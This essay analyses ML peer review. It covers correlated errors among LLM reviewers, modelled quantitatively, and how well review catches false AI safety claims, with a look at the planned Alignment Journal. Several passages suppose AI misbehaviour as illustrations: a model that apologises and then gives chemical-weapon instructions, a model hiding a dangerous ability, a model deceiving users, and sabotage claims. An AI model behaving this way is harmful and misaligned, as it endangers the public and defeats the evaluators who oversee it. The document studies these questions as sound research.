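Cortes and Lawrence tested the validity of the 2014 scores by comparing them with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

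The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation, so some difference between the two groups would appear even if reviewers judged good and bad papers equally well. A correlation of 0.22 is also weak, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations measure influence rather than quality, and a flawed safety benchmark can be cited hundreds of times because it is easy to run.

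Some researchers go further and regard high agreement as a bad sign. Bornmann and colleagues cite the view that too much agreement means the reviewers are too similar and some are redundant. This makes sense when errors are hard to spot. Suppose a paper reports that a model refused every request for help with a chemical weapon, but its test counts any answer that begins with an apology as a refusal, even if it goes on to give instructions. If only one committee has a reviewer who reads the scoring code, the committees will disagree, and a consistency experiment will record this as noise. The experiment will record agreement if nobody on either committee reads the code and both miss the flaw.

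*APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that committees of LLM reviewers are more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS. This consistency benefits authors who want decisions to depend less on chance, but it doesn't show that the LLM committees make better decisions.

### A simple model of shared errors

LLM reviews could make a panel both more consistent and less accurate, as a simple model shows. In the model, each review's score is the paper's true quality plus an error. Language models write m of a paper's k reviews. Every error has variance σ², the errors of any two LLM reviews have correlation ρ, and all other pairs of errors are independent.

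Each review contributes σ² to the variance of the total error. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of LLM reviews adds another ρσ², because their errors tend to point the same way. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²[k + m(m − 1)ρ] ÷ k²

With n independent reviews the variance would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth k² ÷ [k + m(m − 1)ρ] independent reviews.

The table below uses four reviews and an illustrative ρ of 0.5. The second column gives the share of papers with each number of LLM reviews if models generated 21% of all reviews, as Pangram's count suggests for ICLR 2026, and the LLM reviews were spread at random. For the last two columns, the error variance is twice the variance in quality, so the scores of two human reviewers have a correlation of one third. These columns also use a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of LLM reviewers on different committees.

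| LLM reviews out of four | Share of papers | Equivalent independent reviews | Correlation between two such committees | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 4.0 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 41% | 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 17% | 3.2 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3% | 2.3 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.6 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

As LLM reviews replace human ones, the two committees agree with each other more, but their scores follow the papers' true quality less closely. Both committees are making the same mistakes, and in a consistency experiment their higher agreement would look like an improvement.

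A single LLM review does no harm in this model because it has no other LLM review to share errors with. At a 21% share, only the 20% of papers with two or more LLM reviews are affected, and the average panel is equivalent to about 3.75 independent reviews. The loss grows roughly with the square of the LLM share. If LLMs generated half of all reviews, the average panel would be equivalent to only 2.9. The loss would also be larger if LLM reviews clustered on certain papers, for instance in new fields with few experts, and smaller if, as seems likely, LLMs supplied the judgement in fewer than 21% of reviews.

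### What the error correlation might be

Nobody seems to have measured ρ, the correlation between reviewers' errors, for the LLM reviews that people actually submit. The nearest figure comes from the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, in which two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for human reviewers. These scores reflect the papers' quality as well as the reviewers' errors. If human reviewers agree only because they recognise quality, quality accounts for 14% of the variation in scores and error for the other 86%. Assuming the same split for the models, their error correlation is (0.49 − 0.14) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.41. Four reviews would then be equivalent to 3.3 independent reviews if LLMs wrote two of them, and to 1.8 if LLMs wrote all four.

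That estimate counts everything the models share with each other but not with people as error. If some of that is good judgement, the true ρ is lower. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), a report on an experimental conference, found almost the same score correlation, an average of 0.48 among three LLM reviewers. In both studies the models had identical instructions, which probably raised the correlation. But each study used different models, and two reviewers who both use ChatGPT may get even more similar answers.

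*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is more direct because it planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each AI reviewing system caught. The correlation between two systems' catches ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, depending on the pair. Systems with similar overall success rates often caught different errors, which fits Litvak's finding that pooling several systems' comments catches far more errors than any one system does.

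Studies of other tasks give an even wider range:

- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models chose the better of two answers. Their error correlation was 0.21, which made them worth 3.5 independent judges.
- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine models were worth 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.
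- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models made forecasts, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

Running the same model repeatedly adds the least. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. When all the reviews come from LLMs, together they are worth at most 1/ρ independent reviews, however many there are. At a ρ of 0.5, a hundred LLM reviews would be worth less than two independent ones.

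The correlation could also rise as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same company or were more accurate. More accurate models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be harder for another model to catch.

### Where the model is too harsh on LLMs

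The calculation assumes that LLM reviews are as error-prone as human ones, but they may be less so. Guo's tests suggest that current models can rank papers at least as well as an additional human reviewer. If an LLM's errors had half the variance of a human's, with ρ still at 0.5, replacing one or two of four human reviews would raise the panel's worth from 4.0 to about 4.6. Replacing three would leave it at 4.0, and replacing all four would lower it to 3.2. A mixed panel can therefore be better than an all-human one even when an all-LLM panel is worse. Adding an LLM review to four human ones is safer still, because it keeps every human review.

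Human reviewers' errors are not fully independent either. Reviewers read the same papers, follow the same fashions and may all overlook the same appendix. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, errors among human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If human reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.1, four reviews would be equivalent to only 3.1 independent ones, and the loss from switching to LLMs would be smaller than the table implies.

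However, the model assumes that errors are equally likely to raise or lower a score. It therefore leaves out the leniency of LLM-assisted reviews, which remains when several of them are averaged.

### How a compressed score becomes a lost vote

Even an accurate review can be useless for ranking papers if the model's scores vary as little as those that Sharma and colleagues got from GPT-4o. Suppose a model gives every paper a 6 on ICLR's ten-point scale. Paper A gets 8, 8 and 6 from its three human reviewers, an average of 7.33, and paper B gets 5, 5 and 3, an average of 4.33. Adding the model's score changes the averages to 7.0 and 4.75. The papers stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks by a quarter. The area chair sees four scores for each paper, but only the three human scores help to rank them.

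If every paper had one such review, the conference could rank papers just as well as with three reviewers. The ranking is less fair when only some papers have one, because a constant score in the middle of the scale lowers the averages of strong papers and raises those of weak ones. Paper C, with four human reviews averaging 7.2, now ranks above paper A, although A's human reviewers rated it higher.

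Huang's simulation gives a rough idea of how much disagreement between committees increases when each loses a vote. For ICLR 2025, reducing each committee from four reviewers to three raised disagreement from 24.2% to 26.7%, and a further cut to two raised it to 30.3%. The increase may be smaller in practice, because area chairs also read the comments.

Lost votes increase disagreement between committees and shared errors reduce it, so the effects could partly cancel out. If NeurIPS repeated its experiment today and again found 23% disagreement, its decisions might still have become less accurate. To find out, the organisers would have to include papers with known errors and count how many each committee caught.

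## How well review screens safety claims

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often review catches false safety claims, either by giving the same safety papers to two committees or by planting errors in safety papers alone. The closest evidence is a small study that compared AI reviews of safety papers with those papers' official reviews. Figures for ICLR's subject areas add a little, and several safety results that passed review and later failed show what reviewers can miss.

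### AI reviewers on 48 safety papers

Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, collected 48 papers on AI safety and alignment from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. With the help of language models, Jin extracted 670 separate concerns from the official reviews and discussions, about 14 per paper, and recorded what the area chair made of each one after the authors' rebuttal. In the rejected papers, 79 concerns were decisive, meaning the area chair treated them as reasons to reject.

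Jin then ran four public AI reviewing systems on the papers, three times each, and checked which of the official concerns they raised. An AI concern counted as a match only if it addressed the same problem, not just the same topic. Three of the systems used Claude Opus.

| System, using Claude Opus | Concerns per paper | Official concerns found in rejected papers | Accepted papers it would also have accepted | Concerns on accepted papers that it treated as decisive |
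|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 10.6 | 44% | 2.8% | 49% |
| Repeated self-revision | 11.5 | 44% | 8.3% | 36% |
| Structured review in stages | 8.3 | 17% | 34.7% | 37% |

Of these three, the single-prompt system tied for finding the most official concerns but was the worst at judging how much each one mattered. On a typical accepted paper, it called about five problems fatal, while the area chair had found no fatal problems. An area chair would therefore have little reason to take its warning more seriously when a paper's safety claim really was false.

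The acceptance figures are less reliable than the rest because most of the systems give no verdict, so Jin inferred one from the text and treated unclear cases as rejections. Other ways of reading the same reviews gave very different results. But the self-revising system does give a verdict, and it still rejected over 90% of the accepted papers.

By contrast, the LLM-assisted reviews that people submitted to ICLR were lenient. One reason for the difference may be that nobody edited the AI reviews before Jin counted their concerns. The choice of model also matters, as it did in Guo's tests. With the same prompts, GPT-4o listed about half as many concerns as Claude Opus.

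Jin used the area chair's view as the standard, but area chairs make mistakes, so some of the supposedly false alarms may have been real flaws that the conference overlooked. An audit of 200 AI concerns with no match in the official record suggested that many were legitimate. The sample also contains no papers from other fields, so it can't show whether AI reviewers do worse on safety papers than on others.

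### A challenge that never reached the final paper

The official reviewers of one accepted paper in Jin's sample raised a valid criticism, which the area chair considered resolved after the rebuttal, but the final version did not include the fix. The single-prompt system, which saw only that version, found the same weakness and treated it as decisive.

The same AI review listed five other concerns and treated two of them as decisive. The authors had already addressed one of these, and the other was invented. The first warning would have helped someone deciding whether to rely on the paper, but they would have needed to know the paper well to distinguish it from the two mistaken ones.

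Across all 48 papers, area chairs considered 170 of the 670 concerns resolved. For 40 of these, the version of the paper that Jin gave the AI systems did not contain the fix. The systems saw the original submissions of rejected papers, which could not include later changes, so these 40 are not necessarily all broken promises. Conferences could use a model to check whether the final version of an accepted paper includes the changes that persuaded its reviewers. This is a narrower task than judging the paper, and a person could quickly confirm the result.

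### Scores and decisions by subject area

Sharma and colleagues controlled for ICLR subject area in their regression, which allows comparison of average scores between areas. In the combined 2024 and 2025 data, papers on learning theory scored 0.38 points higher than papers on causal reasoning, the reference area, and papers on transfer and lifelong learning scored 0.30 lower. The area that contains safety was not among the six that differed significantly from causal reasoning. Given the standard errors for those six, its estimated difference was probably below about 0.15 points.

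Reviewers don't seem to score the area that includes safety papers unusually high or low. But the area also covers fairness, privacy and other societal topics, so scores for safety papers could still differ from the rest. The score comparison also pools human and LLM-assisted reviews, so it can't show whether LLM-assisted reviews are especially lenient towards safety papers.

Papers on different topics with similar review scores don't always get similar decisions. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% for the five most successful topics and 6.6% for the five least successful. These topics are the extremes; in 2026, the median gap between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points.

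ICLR's 2024 area for societal topics, which included safety, was among the three areas with the largest disadvantages. Xu and colleagues caution that ICLR used these three labels only that year and that authors may have interpreted them differently. Of their narrower topics, the closest to safety is hallucination mitigation, which aims to stop models from making things up. ICLR accepted 28.7% of papers on that topic in 2026, close to the conference average of 28.5%.

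*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 human and 9,000 LLM-generated reviews of ICLR 2026 papers about language models, the subject of much current safety research. The average score was 4.13 in the human reviews and 4.43 in the LLM-generated ones. This gap of 0.30 is about the same as Pangram found across the whole conference, so LLM-generated reviews do not seem unusually generous towards papers about language models. As with Pangram's figures, the two kinds of review covered different papers, which could account for some of the gap.

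Baumann and colleagues measured how much more alike AI-generated reviews were than other reviews in each subject area. The difference ranged from 0.02 standard deviations in causal reasoning to 0.45 in infrastructure, with safety in between.

None of these studies gives separate figures for safety papers on how many reviews LLMs wrote, how lenient those reviews were, or how well the human reviewers agreed.

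### A test that public data would allow

Researchers could answer all three questions for ICLR 2026 without running a new experiment. The conference's reviews and decisions are public, and so are Pangram's labels for individual reviews. The labels are imperfect but have some independent support. Baumann and colleagues found 58 reviews that authors had alleged were AI-generated, and Pangram had labelled 50 of them fully AI-generated.

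The first task would be to identify the safety papers, since ICLR's own subject area is too broad. Silva had a language model screen papers for safety and ethics, then confirm the likely ones in a second stage. When a different model repeated the screening, the two agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases. High agreement is easy to reach when most papers have nothing to do with safety, but agreement was still high after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.89).

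Safety papers made up roughly 8% of accepted papers in 2026. If they made up the same share of the 19,490 papers under review, there would be about 1,560 of them, with about 6,000 reviews. That is enough to estimate the share of AI-generated reviews to within about one percentage point, not counting detector errors.

Leniency would be harder to measure, because it requires papers with both human and AI-generated reviews. Baumann and colleagues had 8,015 of these, so about 640 would be safety papers. Russo and colleagues' estimate had a margin of error of about 0.055 points with 3,357 papers, which implies about 0.13 with 640. Researchers could probably detect a gap as large as the 0.24 points found in earlier years, but they could not tell whether the gap for safety papers was 0.24 or 0.30.

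Reviewer agreement on safety papers could be estimated more precisely. Across the whole conference, the scores two human reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of 0.18, based on 112,180 pairs of reviews. Safety papers would supply about 9,000 pairs, enough to detect a difference of a few hundredths from the conference-wide correlation.

Huang's simulation needs only scores and decisions, so it could estimate how often two committees would disagree about safety papers. But it applies one decision rule to all of a year's papers, and Xu and colleagues found that the same score can lead to different decisions depending on the topic. The rule would first need to be fitted to safety papers.

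These tests would show whether safety papers get unusual reviews. To find out whether reviewers catch false claims, researchers would also need safety papers with known errors.

### Safety results that failed after review

Some known errors come from published papers. Adversarial robustness research, for instance, studies how to stop people from fooling a model with slightly altered inputs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers ICLR had accepted that year, all supported by experiments rather than proofs. Using stronger tests, they defeated six completely and a seventh partially, under the conditions each paper had set.

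By 2018, researchers knew that they had to test a defence against attackers who adapt to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated another thirteen defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The papers proposing those defences included attempts at such tests, but these were too weak.

Benchmarks can also fail by measuring something other than what their names suggest. TruthfulQA, which appeared at the language-processing conference ACL in 2022, tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its main version asks models to write answers, but many researchers used a cheaper multiple-choice version. In a 2025 online post, *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner and Kurzeja showed that simple rules could get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the wording of the options gave away the answers. This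 undermined multiple-choice scores as a measure of truthfulness, but not the original findings about written answers. TruthfulQA's creators then released a new multiple-choice format.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when its model had only become more capable.

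Later work can also narrow a finding without overturning it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (NeurIPS 2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts. It pointed to certain middle layers, and editing one of those layers changed what the model stated, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that edits to other layers could work as well or better, and that causal tracing did not help predict which layer was best. The editing method still worked, but its success was no longer good evidence of where the model stored a fact.

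In all of these cases, researchers found the problem by running new experiments. Conference reviewers rarely do that, so blaming them for carelessness would be unfair. An AI reviewer that only read the PDF would probably have missed most of the problems too. One that could run code might have found the problem with TruthfulQA, since the data were public and the test required few resources.

These cases are well known because the results failed, so they don't show how often safety results fail. They also provide little evidence about LLM reviews, since the conferences accepted most of these papers on human review alone, before ChatGPT existed.

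### Finding no danger

As the failed defences illustrate, a claim that a system is safe often rests on a search that found nothing wrong, and such a result is only as reliable as the search.

Suppose a company tests a model with n random requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when f ≈ 3/n, so rates up to about 3/n remain reasonably plausible. After 300 requests, the model could still answer harmfully 1% of the time, or 10,000 times in a million uses. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but people who want harmful answers will look for requests the company didn't think of.

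Random sampling is less relevant when the question is whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the ability exists, and d the chance that the testers would find it if it did. After they find nothing, the probability that the ability exists is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 30% and the testers are very good (d = 0.9), this falls to about 4%. If they are poor (d = 0.3), it falls only to 23%. The sentence "we found no evidence of the ability" would be true in both cases. A reviewer has to estimate d from the description of the tests, including how much time the testers had, what tools they used and whether they had found such abilities in other models.

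The evidence on LLM reviewers' habits comes from other papers, so applying it here is an inference. Models often ask for additional comparisons, so they might well ask for a stronger search. But if a model asks this of every paper, the request doesn't help the area chair tell a thorough search from a weak one. The errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions, which matter especially when a result depends on how thoroughly the authors searched.

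Newer LLM reviewers could help check the test details in appendices, which human reviewers may skip. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), a study of 2,000 papers, found that many of the major criticisms in reviews by newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were about material deep in the appendix. It treats this as a fault because the criticisms often concerned optional experiments or minor supporting details. In a paper that claims a model is safe, however, such details may show how hard the authors looked for unsafe behavior.

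Another risk is that models give lower scores to heavily hedged papers. Authors who expect an AI reviewer may be tempted to write "the model does not sabotage its users" instead of the better-supported claim "we found no sabotage in these 300 tests".

### Closed models and disputed concepts

Many important safety claims concern models that only their developers can fully inspect. An outside reviewer usually can't examine the training data, repeat the training or test a version without safeguards. A company that sells access to its model may still change or withdraw the model before the paper appears. The reviewer then has to trust the authors' account of what happened.

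An AI reviewer also can't tell that a test was badly run if the company's report of it is consistent, though it may notice when two numbers in the report contradict each other. A careful review might even make the company's safety claim look more trustworthy than it is, because readers may not realise that nobody checked the underlying results.

Other claims are hard to check because researchers disagree about what the words mean. Suppose a paper reports that a model deceives its users in 12% of conversations. One reviewer may count any avoidable false statement as deception, while another requires evidence that the model represents the truth internally and is trying to create a false belief. They could agree on every number in the paper and still disagree about whether the model deceives users. The Alignment Journal's organisers note that the field has few settled conventions about methods,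 so they doubt that checks designed for clinical trials or standard machine learning benchmarks would transfer well.

The general evidence on LLM reviews is mixed on this point. Participants in the AAAI pilot complained that its AI reviews showed a shallow grasp of research areas, and the system was worst at finding planted weaknesses in a paper's significance. This suggests that LLM reviewers would have trouble with disputed concepts. But Teo and colleagues found that AI reviews focused more on validity than human reviews did. An LLM review could at least include questions about how the authors define deception and why their test measures it, which would be useful even if the model could not judge the answers.

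### Where experts are scarce

AI reviews may help most when a paper has no suitable human reviewer. The alternative is then a reviewer from another specialty, who may not know the standard objections to a new kind of safety test. In the study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, an AI reviewer covered about as many of a human reviewer's points as a second human did. The AI might compare even better with a reviewer who had never worked in the area.

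The argument is strongest when a conference adds a clearly labeled AI review to the human ones. Secret use of LLMs could make the shortage of experts worse, because LLM-generated reviews may cluster on topics that few reviewers understand. If LLMs generated 35% of reviews of safety papers instead of 21%, the proportion of papers with at least two such reviews out of four would rise from about 20% to 44%.

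A conference or journal could also use a model to find expert human reviewers. This is the Alignment Journal's first priority for AI tools. Its organisers expect LLMs to be good at this task because the models can draw on information about a great many researchers and recognise when two fields describe the same idea in different words. An editor can also ignore a bad suggestion more easily than a bad review, which may affect the decision on a paper.

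### Checks outside the conferences

Forum readers can respond to a safety claim quickly, but their attention is uneven. The Alignment Journal's organisers write that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, while most get no deep expert review unless they are very popular. The organisers have an interest in pointing out a gap they hope to fill, but uneven attention is what one would expect when readers choose what to read. A paper may have no critical comments because it is sound or because nobody has checked it.

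Replication is a stronger test than review, since a second team has to obtain the result itself. It can expose faults that no reader could find, as the work on adversarial defences did. But it takes much more time, and a failed replication usually comes after other people have started to rely on the original. A team that repeats a flawed test can also get the same misleading result, so the more useful replications of safety claims change the test and try to make the claim fail. Outside researchers may not have the access to closed models that replication requires.

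Since late 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. This addresses the problem of closed models more directly than any change to peer review could. An evaluator inside a company may be able to talk to the people who ran a test, look at results the company left out and repeat the test on the same model. They can therefore help establish d in the formula above, the chance that the testers would have found a danger.

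Evaluators are not a substitute for independent reviewers. They depend on the company for access, and readers learn only what the evaluators are free to publish. A small team can also examine only some of a company's claims. Ideally, evaluators would confirm what the company did, and outside reviewers would judge whether its conclusions followed.

### The Alignment Journal

In its launch announcement, the Alignment Journal named eight senior editors and seven advisers and began inviting submissions of selected papers. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have announced that they were open.

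Its main remedy for hurried reviews is to pay reviewers. The organisers expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. In one proposed schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, with double pay for an excellent review and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

The organisers tried smaller payments at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where they budgeted about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to respond after the conference. The organisers suggest tying pay to the whole discussion, though the first reports might have been prompt because of the conference deadline rather than the pay. Some safety experts, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and many foreign students, can't accept payment.

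The journal also plans to publish a "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper. In one to three paragraphs, a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who should read it. Authors who cannot agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors can withdraw the paper. The abstract could be especially useful for safety claims, because officials and journalists would see the main caveats alongside the result, whereas with a conference paper they may see only that it was accepted. The right to withdraw gives authors some power to soften the criticism, but the organisers report very little conflict over reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY.

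Under the plan, reviewers would not see any AI report until they had submitted their first reports, which should keep those reports more independent of each other. Two reviewers could still consult the same chatbot beforehand, but the rule that they disclose their AI use would at least alert the editor to that possibility. Reviewers remain responsible for any errors they repeat.

The Alignment Journal's scope is a larger limitation. The journal seeks claims that would still matter if a particular model or benchmark disappeared. It welcomes refutations of published results and rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier models. But it will normally decline, without review, new benchmark papers and evaluations of a model's capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. It will also decline interpretability papers that describe what researchers found in a model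 without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

These rules suit a journal about understanding alignment, and the last rule might have forced a clearer argument about what causal tracing can show. But the journal would probably not cover a new benchmark like TruthfulQA or a routine report that a company's latest model lacks a dangerous ability. Conference reviewers, forum readers and evaluators with access to the models will still have to check that work.
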